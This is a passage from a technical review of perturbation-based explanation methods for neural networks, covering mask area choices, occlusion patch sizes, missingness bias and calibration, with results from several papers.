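Because the mask's borders are smooth, the area loss also depends on its shape. With the kernel above and a target of four pixels, three adjacent cells at 1 produce 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, while two isolated cells each produce 0.5, 1, 0.5. Both masks add up to 4, but the first has a loss of 0.5 and the second a loss of 1. The loss therefore favours compact regions with short borders, as the roughness penalty did in meaningful perturbation. A large $\lambda$ strengthens this effect, so $\lambda$ can still influence the mask's shape when it no longer influences its size.

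### Growth, the porcupine and the pointing game

Fong and colleagues computed masks for VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs, covering 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. The 5% masks often marked a distinctive part, such as an elephant's tusk or a banjo's fret board, and the 20% masks covered more of the object. When a picture contained several objects of the class, larger masks covered more of them. Randomising the network's weights also changed the masks substantially, which is not true of some gradient-based maps.

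They expected the score to rise with the area, since a larger mask hides less evidence. It did in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, but they compared only areas below $a^*$. In an additive model, the best mask includes the largest contributions first, so its score always rises until it reaches the score of the full picture. The test covers the part of the curve where a rise is most likely. If the test used the six default areas, an image with an $a^*$ of 5% or 10% also has fewer than two smaller areas to compare, so it passes automatically. They don't report how many such images there were.

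Above $a^*$ the score can fall. In one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than keeping all of it, while removing about 20% lowered the score roughly as far as blurring everything. The smaller region may score higher because the rest of the photograph contains counter-evidence, like the negative tiles above, or because the optimisation found an outline or a pattern of blur that raises the score by itself. The two curves don't distinguish between these explanations.

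For the pointing game, Fong and colleagues used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of 20 everyday object categories, and about 50,000 from COCO. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | PASCAL, VGG-16 | PASCAL, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
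| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

Extremal perturbation beat RISE in all four columns but beat Grad-CAM in only one. On the difficult PASCAL images with ResNet-50, however, it scored 78.7% and RISE scored 78.8%.

Each of these numbers comes from four extremal masks combined, because a binary mask has no single highest point. Fong and colleagues added four masks of different areas and smoothed the sum with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 9% of the image's shorter side, about 20 pixels on a 224-pixel image. The highest point of the result lies roughly where the four masks agree, so the pointing game doesn't test whether $a^*$ is a good choice of area.

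### The settings that remain

Fong and colleagues claim that the area constraint and the smooth masks remove all tunable hyperparameters from the optimisation. The claim holds for the trade-off between mask area and class score. Users no longer have to choose a weight for it, and a 10% mask covers the same area however confident the network is. Sarpong and Commey likewise credit the hard constraint with avoiding sensitivity to the penalty weight.

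Several choices have moved outside the optimisation, however. The most visible is the list of areas, which differs from one dataset to another:

| Photographs | Areas tried | Smallest area as a square on a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80% | 50 pixels wide |
| PASCAL | 2.5, 5, 10, 20% | 35 pixels wide |
| COCO | 1.8, 2.5, 5, 10% | 30 pixels wide |

Fong and colleagues used smaller areas for COCO because its objects are smaller. This is sensible, but it requires knowing the objects' sizes beforehand. Even the smallest ImageNet area is nearly nine times the area of the 19-pixel tennis ball in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Fong and colleagues don't report how the pointing-game scores would change with a different list of areas.

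The target score matters as much. In the ten-tile example, accepting 80% of the original score lowers the target from 6 to 4.8. A single tile meets this target, so $a^*$ falls from 20% to 10%. The method gives no basis for choosing between the two targets. The full score is a natural reference, but in a picture with strong counter-evidence, a mask can reach it with a small area.

The smoothing kernel sets the narrowest detail that a mask can isolate, and the strongest blur sets how much evidence remains outside the mask. If the blur leaves the class recognisable, a tiny mask may be enough to restore the full score. The main text of the 2019 paper does not give the kernel's width in pixels or the maximum blur. A user also has to choose whether the replacement value is blur or black, whether to use the preservation or deletion version, and how many steps to run.

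Masking a network's internal channels, each of which holds one learned feature, involves fewer choices than masking the image. Fong and colleagues applied the area loss to the 528 channels of a layer of GoogLeNet. The mask has one value per channel, and its area is measured in channels. Channels have no neighbours, so the mask needs no smoothing, and multiplying a channel by 0 replaces the blur. They tried 21 areas from 1 to 528 channels. In one example, 25 channels were enough to reach the original class score.

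### Why "smallest" depends on the search

Fong and colleagues argue that an extremal mask describes a whole family of perturbations, because any smaller mask must score below the target. A smooth mask of area $b < a^*$ can't score higher than $m_b$, the best mask of that area, and $m_b$ must score below the target, or $a^*$ would have been smaller. Each step relies on a condition that the software meets only approximately.

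The argument covers only smooth masks, although the printed statement refers to all masks. A scattered, adversarial mask with a smaller area may well reach the target, but such masks are excluded deliberately. A wider kernel leaves fewer masks to choose from, so it can raise $a^*$ for the same picture and network.

The argument also assumes that $m_b$ is the best mask of its area, but gradient descent may stop at a worse one. If it misses a 10% mask that reaches the target and finds one at 20%, the program reports 20%. This result doesn't show whether the network needs more of the picture or the search failed at the smaller area.

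Finally, the sweep must include every area, but the ImageNet list has only six. An $a^*$ of 20% means that the program's mask at 10% failed, so even with perfect optimisation the true value may lie anywhere above 10%, up to 20%. It could also be lower, because the score need not rise steadily with the area and might reach the target between two areas that failed. Photographs with true values of 11% and 20% both get an $a^*$ of 20%, while one with a true value of 21% gets 40%.

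A sweep can also suggest an order of importance that the masks don't have, because the program learns each mask separately and a 10% mask need not contain the 5% mask. This can happen even if every search finds the best mask. Suppose three regions each cover 5% of the picture. Region A scores 6 alone and B and C score 4 each, but B and C together score 12 because the network responds more strongly to the combination. Adding B or C to A gives 10. The best 5% mask is then A, and the best 10% mask is B with C. If B and C together scored only 8, the best 10% mask would contain A. When masks fail to nest, the cause may therefore be an interaction between cues or only an unlucky optimisation. Repeating each search from several starting points would help to distinguish the two.

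### Time series and the true share of evidence

In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) extended the area loss to time series with many measurements at each step. Their method, Dynamask, gives every measurement at every time step a mask value. It computes each measurement's replacement from neighbouring times, for instance as a moving average. An optional penalty discourages jumps in the mask from one step to the next.

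Dynamask also changes the target from maximising a score to minimising the difference between the predictions for the masked and original series. A region that raises the score above its original value, as in the porcupine photograph, therefore counts as a poor match. The extremal mask is the one with the smallest area whose error falls below a tolerance.

Unlike photographs, the synthetic tests have a known correct answer. In the first two, Crabbé and van der Schaar used 50 measurements over 50 time steps and a formula that depends on 125 of the 2,500 inputs, or 5%. They tried 50 mask areas from 0.1% to 5% and kept the mask with the lowest error. Averaged over detection cut-offs, Dynamask recovered 58% of the important inputs in one test and 68% in the other, while the four competing methods recovered 14 to 16%. Precision was nearly perfect for every method.

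The largest area Crabbé and van der Schaar tried equals the true share of important inputs. They explain that the error usually stopped falling as the area approached 5%, so a user could have found this limit without knowing the true share. The plateau is clear here because the remaining inputs have no effect. In a trained network, inputs with weak effects may make the error decline gradually, so that choosing where to stop takes judgement.

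In the next test, a trained network classified series in which one of three measurements mattered at each time step. The candidate mask areas ranged from 15% to 35% of the inputs, which includes the true share of one third. Dynamask marked 32% of the inputs as important, compared with 87% for integrated gradients, a gradient-based method. Dynamask came close to the true share partly because none of its candidate masks could cover much more than a third of the inputs. The printed tolerance is also impossible to meet. It is 0.9 times the cross-entropy of the unaltered series, which is already the lowest possible value, so the paper must have used some other rule to choose its published masks.

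For hospital records, the true share of important inputs is unknown. To explain predictions of whether patients in intensive care would die, Dynamask was run with the area set to 10%, or about 149 of 1,488 inputs. Replacing the inputs it chose changed the predictions more than replacing those chosen by other methods. This supports Dynamask's ranking of inputs, but it doesn't show that 10% is the right amount to highlight.

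Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, dropped the area constraint because it was unclear how to choose the area for complex data, and tuning it meant training several masks. On Crabbé and van der Schaar's machine, one mask for a patient took about 4 seconds, while the sweep of 11 areas in the synthetic test took about 50 seconds. Enguehard's method returns to a size penalty and trains a second network to supply the replacement values. A further penalty keeps those values close to zero so that the second network doesn't copy the original series.

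In the test with three measurements, Enguehard obtained a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.78, compared with 0.71 and 0.76 for Dynamask. Dynamask's precision was 0.88 in its original publication, and Enguehard attributes such differences to problems in the original software. The two methods differ in both the size rule and the replacement values, so the comparison can't show that a penalty works better than a fixed area.

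The penalty weight was no easier to choose, either. With the other weight held at 1, Enguehard measured:

| Size weight | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The true answer showed that 1 was a good value. Enguehard kept that value for the hospital records, where no true answer exists.

A range of areas is a compromise between the two approaches. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) uses a loss term that penalises a mask only if it covers less than a minimum area or more than a maximum. For a mask of ten pixels with limits of 20% and 50%, this term pushes the two largest values towards 1 and the five smallest towards 0, and does not constrain the other three. A separate penalty on average area encourages smaller masks. A user who knows only roughly how large the evidence is can set the range to match, but must choose two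 limits instead of one.

### One network for all the areas

In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) train a small network for each photograph that takes a pixel's coordinates and a requested area and returns the mask value there. They sample areas at random between 2.5% and 20% during training, so the same network learns the whole range. Because its output varies continuously with the requested area, the region tends to grow gradually instead of jumping to another part of the picture, as it can when masks are learned separately.

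Gradual growth makes the masks easier to compare, but it doesn't guarantee that they nest. It may also hide a real change. In the example with regions A, B and C, the best mask jumps from one place to another as the area increases from 5% to 10%, and a network that favours gradual change may blend the two solutions.

The area is also not strictly fixed. Byra and Skibbe average the sorted loss over the pixels, give it a weight of 1, and use a probability as the score. With that formula, a binary mask that covers 15% of the image when the user asked for 5% incurs a penalty of 0.10, so the larger mask gives a better total whenever it raises the probability by more than 0.10. They still found that the actual area followed the requested one more steadily than in the original method, which suggests that the original masks don't always meet their requested areas exactly.

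Byra and Skibbe tested individual masks, which was not done in the pointing game. They took the smallest mask that preserved the correct prediction and measured its precision, the share of the mask that lies on the annotated object. On 752 ImageNet photographs with detailed outlines, their method reached 0.68, compared with 0.63 for extremal perturbation, 0.58 for Grad-CAM and 0.36 for RISE. On 2,230 difficult PASCAL images with rectangular annotations, their method reached 0.44 and extremal perturbation reached 0.46, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison with RISE and Grad-CAM is less strict because they chose by hand the cut-offs that turned those methods' maps into masks.

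Training takes about three minutes per photograph, and different random starting weights sometimes produced masks for the same picture that didn't overlap. Each mask could preserve the prediction, as in the example of the two dogs. Byra and Skibbe then searched for such alternatives by penalising overlap with earlier masks. Precision fell from 0.68 for the first mask to 0.42 for the second and 0.30 for the third. For a photograph of a boat, later masks covered the water and the sky. A single mask at $a^*$ gives the size of one sufficient region, but other regions of similar size may preserve the prediction equally well.

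### One smooth outline and a return to a penalty

Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, restrict the shape much further. Their mask is a single region around a movable centre, with an outline at distance

$$r(\theta) = r_0 + \text{a sum of } K \text{ waves in } \theta$$

in each direction $\theta$. A straight line from the centre to any point in the region stays inside it, a property called star-convexity. With five waves, the outline has 13 adjustable numbers: two for the centre, one for the average radius and two for each wave. It can't break into scattered pixels, which removes most of the freedom that adversarial masks exploit.

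The score compares embeddings, the lists of features that a network computes from a picture. The embedding should stay similar to the original when the network sees only the region, and become dissimilar when the region is blurred away. Larger regions help with both, so something has to limit the area. Karimzadeh and colleagues use a penalty whose weight adapts during the search:

$$\lambda_a = \min\left(5,\ \frac{1}{1-c}\right),$$

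where $c$ is the similarity between the original embedding and the preserved one. The weight is 1 when the similarity is 0, 2 when it is 0.5, and 5 from 0.8 upwards. Size therefore matters most once the region preserves the features well. At the maximum weight, extending the region by 1% of the image must improve the score by 0.05 to be worthwhile.

Karimzadeh and colleagues prefer this to a fixed area for two reasons: it finds a compact region without manual tuning, and it worked well across different types of image. Similarity is also bounded, so the trade-off depends less on the network's confidence in a class than in meaningful perturbation. The user still has to choose how much weight to give area, which they describe as a matter of preference. They also built a fixed-area version and ran it with targets from 10% to 70%. As expected, similarity was lower for small regions.

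They compared the two methods on 100 ImageNet and 100 COCO photographs, using a standard ResNet-50 and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. The table gives the share of each map's total score that falls inside the annotation:

| Network and photographs | Extremal contour | Extremal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, COCO | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| DINO, COCO | 0.652 | 0.538 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.779 | 0.806 |
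| DINO, ImageNet | 0.814 | 0.758 |

The contour did better in three of the four comparisons, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all four. A single rounded outline also fits photographs of compact objects well, so a higher overlap score may reflect the shape of the objects more than the evidence the network used.

Evidence that the outlines match what the network uses is weaker. Karimzadeh and colleagues report a faithfulness correlation of 0.045 for DINO on ImageNet, compared with −0.052 for extremal perturbation. Their appendix reverses the order, listing −0.033 and 0.010 respectively, and both confidence intervals there include zero. For ResNet-50, extremal perturbation scored higher in both sets of results. A contour also took longer than a dense mask, averaging 8.6 seconds compared with 6.1, despite having only 13 numbers to adjust.

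When they started the outline from nine positions in one picture, it settled on the same object each time. That stability is useful, but the method still restricts the region's shape. The radius can't fall below 0.1 on a scale where the image is 2 units wide, so on a 224-pixel image every region contains a disc about 22 pixels across. A single outline can cover a ring only by including its centre, and two separate cues only by including background between them. Karimzadeh and colleagues allow several outlines for pictures with several objects, which requires choosing how many to use. They found that even several outlines captured elongated objects poorly, so the narrow river from the flood images would remain difficult.

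## What must be known about the data and the model

A perturbed region works best when it is about as large as one piece of the evidence that the model uses. A much smaller region can leave enough evidence in place to keep the score high, and a much larger one merges the evidence with whatever lies beside it. But the size of the evidence is part of what the map is supposed to show, so the advice to match it is circular. For example, to match the region to the 30 pixels of face that a network uses to identify dogs, someone would already have to know that the network uses them, and would then have little need for an occlusion map.

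Choosing the side of a sliding square, the number of superpixels, the weight on mask size or a fixed mask area means guessing the size of the evidence the network uses. Facts about the images and the network can narrow the guess. The size of the object is the easiest fact to obtain, but it is easy to confuse with the size of the evidence.

### Object size and evidence size

Suppose that three networks correctly label the same photograph as "dog", and that the dog is 120 pixels wide:

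| Evidence the network uses | Region a test must hide | Effect of a 120-pixel patch over the dog |
|---|---|---|
| The face, 30 pixels wide | The face | A large drop that doesn't separate the face from the body |
| A lead lying beside the dog | The lead, outside the dog's outline | No drop |
| Fur, any visible piece of which is enough | Nearly the whole dog | A large drop in the right place |

An annotator would draw the same box around the dog in all three cases. The box gives a good patch size only for the third network, and the user can't tell from the box which of the three networks they have.

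The evidence can also be larger than the object. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, points out that ships usually appear on the sea. A network could learn to predict "ship" from the water, and its evidence would then fill most of the picture while the ship takes up a few pixels. The paper also describes the opposite case, where one type of land cover spans most of a scene but only a small part of it is distinctive enough to identify the type.

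### Sizes, repetition, edges and resolution

One patch size can suit a whole dataset only if the objects in it have similar sizes. Suppose that the tumours in a set of brain scans are roughly spherical and range from 5 to 40 millimetres across, and that each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, is 1 millimetre wide. A cube of 15 voxels per side can hide the smallest tumour completely, but the tumour fills only 2% of the cube, so the test removes mostly other tissue. The same cube hides at most 10% of the largest tumour. Both figures improve with a 15-pixel square on a flat slice through the tumour's centre, where the smallest tumour fills 9% of the square and the square hides up to 18% of the largest. The user can't detect either problem from the average tumour size, so they also need to know the spread.

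Repeated evidence is common in remote sensing. Klotz and colleagues note that land-cover images have no background because every part belongs to some class. They add that a class such as forest repeats the same features across the scene. If the hidden patch is smaller than the area the class covers, the score may not drop at all. In one of their examples, a network gave "agricultural land" a probability of 0.90. Covering some of the fields with a black rectangle raised this to 0.99, and the probability was still 0.38 when most of the image was black.

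Redundancy would explain the probability staying at 0.90, but not rising. Either the hidden fields had counted against the class, or the network responded to the black rectangle used as filler. Klotz and colleagues attribute the rise to the filler. Knowing that the class is larger than the patch was therefore not enough to predict even whether the probability would rise or fall.

Repetition also affects explanations based on superpixels. When LIME hides random sets of superpixels, the prediction hardly changes until most of the scene is gone, so LIME fits its linear model mostly to examples with nearly the same prediction. Klotz and colleagues explain that LIME then gives nearly equal importance to every superpixel, although some may matter more than others.

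Superpixels suit a field or a road, whose edges are usually visible. A forest has an outer edge, but no line inside it separates one sufficient piece of texture from the next. Brain scans are difficult because the visible signs of a condition are complex and differ between patients, as Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) mention in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review of 75 studies. A segmentation that suits one patient may therefore suit another badly.

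Munroe and colleagues describe the Swap Test, which uses position instead of edges. It pastes a patch from a patient's scan into the same place in a healthy person's scan, records the change in the model's output, and averages that change over several healthy scans. Because the patch contains real tissue, it doesn't leave a grey or black hole. However, the user must know that the same position holds the same anatomy in both scans, and must still choose the patch size.

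Resolution determines what a number of pixels means in the world. Klotz and colleagues used a 50-pixel occlusion window with a stride of 10, and 15 superpixels for LIME, on three datasets. They gave a practical reason: they wanted to test the settings that remote-sensing researchers use most often. The same settings cover very different areas of ground:

| Dataset | Width of one pixel | Width of the window | Share of the image hidden | Typical width of a superpixel |
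|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 10 m | 500 m | 17% | 310 m |
| DeepGlobe | 0.5 m | 25 m | 17% | 15 m |
| Five Billion Pixels | 4 m | 200 m | 4% | 264 m |

The superpixel widths are based on the assumption that all 15 superpixels are equal squares. A 500-metre window can contain several fields, while a 25-metre window may fit inside a single field.

Klotz and colleagues scored each method by the correlation between the importance of the removed pixels and the resulting drop in the prediction. Occlusion ranked first of the five methods on DeepGlobe (0.75) and Five Billion Pixels (0.81), but on BigEarthNet it scored 0.64, behind Grad-CAM and one other method. The lower score may be due to the 500-metre window, the images' ten spectral bands, some of which rarely contain the zeros used as filler, or the use of a ResNet-50 instead of a ResNet-18. The study used one window size throughout,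 so it can't separate these possible causes.

### Software defaults

A user who doesn't choose a region size gets the default set by the software's developers. In version 0.5.0 of MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the default occlusion box is 15 voxels wide in every spatial dimension, moves one voxel at a time, and is filled with the image's mean value. The source code contains no explanation for the choice of 15.

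MONAI's default box is 15 voxels wide in each dimension, so it hides a 15-millimetre cube on a scan with 1-millimetre voxels. But many scanners produce thick slices. If the pixels are 0.7 millimetres wide and the slices are 5 millimetres apart, the same box is 10.5 millimetres wide and 75 millimetres tall. The default suits only scans with cubic voxels and evidence about the size of the box. MONAI accepts a separate width for each dimension, so a user who knows the spacing could set the box to 21 by 21 by 3 voxels, close to a 15-millimetre cube.

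The old default also fails silently on very small inputs. The program centres the box on each voxel in turn and trims whatever extends past the border. If an image is at most 8 voxels wide in every dimension, the box covers the whole image at every position, and the map has the same value throughout.

A later release of MONAI rejects images smaller than the box and changes the defaults without renaming the function. The box is now 16 voxels wide and overlaps its neighbour by a quarter, which gives a stride of 12. The program darkens the box fully at the centre and less towards the edges, instead of filling it with one value. In two dimensions, this removes about as much as painting 35% of the box black. On a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, the old defaults need 50,176 runs of the network and the new ones need 361. Updating the library without changing the settings can therefore produce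 a noticeably different map from the same network.

### How far a network combines evidence

The receptive field of a unit in a network is the part of the picture that can affect it. In a convolutional network, the architecture fixes its width. If layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ pixels wide and moves them in steps of $s_l$, then

$$R_l = R_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l,$$

where $R_l$ is the width of the receptive field and $j_l$ is the distance between neighbouring units, both measured in pixels of the original picture. Both start at 1. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the result is a receptive field 196 pixels wide, with units 16 pixels apart.

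The layer can combine two cues only if both fit within this width. If a network scores every 33-pixel window separately and averages the results, cues more than 32 pixels apart contribute independently to the raw score. Hiding one then always removes its share, however many copies the picture contains elsewhere, so a small patch would work well on such a network. In VGG-16, the limit is nearly the width of a 224-pixel picture, so it rules out very little, and the layers after the last convolution combine information from the whole picture.

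The receptive field is also a poor estimate of the size of the evidence. Pixels near its edge reach the unit through far fewer connections than pixels near its centre, and usually influence it less. A network with a wide receptive field could use widely spread evidence but may still rely on a detail 20 pixels across.

How far a region must extend before the map shows anything also depends on the network's confidence in the picture. Take a classifier with two classes and evidence spread evenly over the object, and let $L$ be the lead of the winning raw score over the other. Hiding a share $h$ of the evidence leaves a lead of $(1-h)L$, and the probability falls to 0.9 only when this reaches about 2.2. The region must therefore hide a share of

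$$h = 1 - \frac{2.2}{L}.$$

If a class's raw score leads its only rival's by 4, a patch must remove 45% of that lead to bring the class's probability down to 90%. For a lead of 8 it must remove 73%, and for a lead of 12, 82%. A patch size that gives a useful map when the model is unsure can therefore give a blank one when the model is confident, even if the object is the same size in both images. Munroe and colleagues describe the same problem, called saturation, in gradient-based maps. Where the class score is flat, tiny changes to the input don't reveal which features would alter the prediction. Using raw scores avoids the flattening caused by converting scores to probabilities, but not the flattening caused by redundant cues.

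### Missing patches in convolutional networks and transformers

Even a region of the right size is useful only if the network responds sensibly to a picture that is partly replaced with filler. Larger regions replace more of the picture. A 29×29-pixel patch covers 1.7% of a 224×224-pixel picture, while RISE hides about half of the picture in each test.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S, respond when parts of an image are removed. They trained both networks with only random crops and mirror images as variations. They then divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more patches.

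For ResNet-50, the removed patches were painted black. A vision transformer first turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so for ViT-S the tokens of the removed patches were left out. A convolutional network can't skip patches because its filters slide across an unbroken grid.

When half of each picture was blacked out, ResNet-50 assigned many photographs to a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues suggest that it was responding to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new predictions had little relation to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. ViT-S kept its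 original prediction for much longer, and its new predictions tended to be related classes. Jain and colleagues call this distortion of a model's predictions missingness bias.

They ranked patches using a gradient map from a ResNet-50, which they describe as a rough guide, so some of the "least salient" patches may have contained evidence. But the predictions also shifted towards the same few classes when they removed patches at random, and lost evidence alone wouldn't explain why so many different photographs were classified as crosswords.

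ResNet-50 also showed the bias with patches of 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels, and with superpixels. The bias was weaker for very large patches, probably because the disruption depends on the amount of artificial edge as well as the hidden area. In a checkerboard that hides half of a 224-pixel picture, squares of 16 pixels have a combined outline of 6,272 pixels, while squares of 56 pixels have only 1,792. Larger regions may therefore reduce the bias in LIME and RISE, which hide many regions at once. They don't have this benefit in sliding-patch occlusion, where enlarging the single patch increases both the hidden area and the outline.

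The comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches painted black. It still did much better than ResNet-50, but not as well as with missing tokens, so both the architecture and the removal method contribute. The architecture may matter because a transformer's attention layers can give little weight to an uninformative tile, while a convolutional filter at the border of a black square always mixes the edge into its output.

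Training also affects how well a model tolerates missing patches. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks on pictures with half of the patches missing. ResNet-50 became far more tolerant, whereas ViT-S behaved much as before. The random crops in the original training had not given ResNet-50 this tolerance, perhaps because a crop removes the surroundings of an object without leaving a hole in it. However, the retrained ResNet-50 is a different model and may have learned to use more cues, so a map of what it uses may not hold for the original.

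Missingness bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filler colours and compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the overlap was almost as low as between random maps. They then removed regions in order of importance and compared how fast different rankings changed ResNet-50's answers. LIME's ranking for that network did about as well as one made for another ResNet-50, one made for ViT-S, and a random one. Masks learned on a 14-by-14 grid, as in meaningful perturbation, also did no better than random. In the same test on ViT-S, the ranking made for ViT-S was clearly the best.

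The result for ResNet-50 doesn't prove that its maps were wrong, because the test also blackens patches, and the network may have been responding to the damage regardless of which patches the ranking selected. After retraining, ResNet-50's own ranking did best, which suggests that the original test could not tell good maps from bad ones.

Leaving out tokens restricts the regions that can be tested, because they have to fit the token grid. When a region covered only part of a token's patch, Jain and colleagues dropped the whole token. They describe the extra area as slight, but for a single small region it can be large. A region of 14 by 14 pixels, placed at random on a grid of patches the same size, touches almost four tokens on average, so the test removes almost four times the intended area. The technique also doesn't work for a learned mask with in-between values, since a token is either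 present or absent. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the outline of the missing region is still available to the network.

Later work gives mixed evidence on how well transformers handle masked pictures. In a few selected examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), transformers classified partly masked pictures correctly when the masked tokens were left out, while ResNet-50 predicted plausible but wrong classes. These examples don't show how often this happens. In *Inpainting the Gaps*, Badisa and Channappayya (2024) were concerned that masking pixels makes test pictures unlike the training data for transformers as well. They instead replaced annotated parts of objects with plausible content, and the evaluation scores of explanation methods became higher and more consistent across three ways of training a vision transformer. Higher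 scores don't prove that the test is better, but the change shows that how a part is removed still matters for transformers.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the clearest counterexample in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They trained the transformer ViT-B/16 to find tumours in brain scans. It correctly classified one scan as "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they blackened irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Across the dataset, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy", even when it spared the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. On an attribution map, the irrelevant patches would therefore look like evidence for a tumour.

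Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after masking. If $p_c$ is the share of unaltered images that it assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after masking, the bias is

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If the network classifies half of the scans as healthy before masking and 90% afterwards, the bias measure is about 0.37. If the shares stay the same, it is 0. After retraining on randomly masked images, the bias was only 0.0007 for the brain scans, 0.027 for chest X-rays and 0.022 for images of breast tissue. However, a network that guessed at random in the right proportions would also score 0.

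### Calibration under perturbation

A network can classify a masked image correctly and still give its answer a misleading probability. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is correct, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 are right. Interpreting a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 after masking as lost evidence assumes that the classifier is calibrated on both the original and the masked images.

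Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, tested this assumption on ImageNet. They hid different shares of each picture, filling the hidden parts with zeros or with blur, and estimated the calibration error from at least 5,000 pictures. The error applies the same formula as above to the actual class frequencies and the network's probabilities, so 0 is perfect. The table gives the average over all hidden shares and the value at the worst one:

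| Network | Zeros, average | Zeros, worst | Blur, average | Blur, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.224 | 0.418 | 0.247 | 0.416 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.163 | 0.377 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| ViT | 0.094 | 0.262 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| SigLIP, which matches pictures to text | 0.072 | 0.201 | 0.026 | 0.055 |

For most of the image networks, the error tended to grow with the share of the picture hidden, but ResNet-50's error was largest when only a little was hidden, so a small region is not always a safe choice. Much of ResNet-50's error may also be unrelated to masking. Temperature scaling, the usual correction, divides all raw scores by one number fitted on unaltered pictures. It reduced ResNet-50's average error with zeros from 0.224 to 0.060, but raised the ViT's from 0.094 to 0.117.

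Decker and colleagues also derive how calibration enters a measure of importance. Let $U(S)$ be the average improvement in the network's loss when the parts in $S$ are visible, compared with hiding everything. For the standard classification loss,

$$U(S) = D\big(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing\big) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

The first term compares the real class frequencies $P_Y$ with the prediction for a fully hidden picture, and is the same for every $S$. The second is the information that the prediction $f_S$ carries about the true class $Y$, and the third is the calibration error. Differences in calibration error can therefore account for part of the measured difference between region sizes. For example, if a small and a large patch leave equal information visible, but the calibration error is 0.05 with the small patch and 0.40 with the large one, the large patch appears to remove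 0.35 more, although it removes no more information.

To correct this, Decker and colleagues fit a separate temperature for each range of the share of the picture that is hidden. They used 200 labelled pictures, with ten masked versions of each picture per range. This reduced the worst error by at least 80% for every network in the table. It can also change which region looks most important. Suppose that, in a two-class model, hiding a small region leaves a logit lead of 3 and hiding a large one leaves a lead of 2. The probabilities are then 0.95 and 0.88, so the large region looks more important. If the fitted temperature is 2 for small regions and 1 for large ones, the probabilities become 0.82 and 0.88, and the small region looks more important.

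The evidence that corrected maps are better is more limited. On 200 photographs, the corrected maps changed less when the input changed slightly, and for LIME on the ViT, average sensitivity fell from 1.50 to 1.16. Stronger support comes from numerical tables, where Decker and colleagues removed the top-ranked features and retrained the network. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the corrected rankings and by 24% with the original ones.

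They also prove a bound on how far poor calibration can distort a single explanation, but it is too loose to help in practice. At 95% confidence, the bound on the mean squared difference is at least 4.9, even though that quantity can't exceed 4 because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1.

Temperature scaling doesn't change which class scores highest, so it couldn't have restored the "tumor" answer in the brain scan. Sridhar and colleagues fit a linear correction, $Wz + b$, to the network's raw scores $z$. They train it to reproduce the network's answer for the unmasked image, and recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the image hidden because the bias varies with that fraction. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did, or than Jain and colleagues' method of altering the transformer to ignore masked patches. However, the training target remains "tumor"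 even when the mask covers the tumour, so the correction can also counteract a drop in the score that reflects lost evidence.

Both corrections change the function that the map explains. They are appropriate for measuring how much evidence for a class the visible parts contain, but explaining why a deployed system reported a probability of 0.98 requires the original probabilities, faults included.

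### Rough knowledge

The circularity is less severe in practice because users rarely start with no information. Many datasets include boxes or outlines, which give the range of object sizes. Klotz and colleagues had land-cover maps for all three of their datasets, and a user could calculate the area of each class from these maps before choosing a window. Radiologists often know how large a type of lesion tends to be, and developers often publish a network's architecture and training recipe.

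Suppose the objects in a set of photographs are between 60 and 120 pixels wide and the network is ViT-B/16, which divides each image into 16-pixel tiles. A reasonable range of patch widths is then 16 to 128 pixels in steps of 16, which gives eight sizes to try instead of more than 200. This range could still be unsuitable if the network relies on the whole background, because the object widths don't describe the background.

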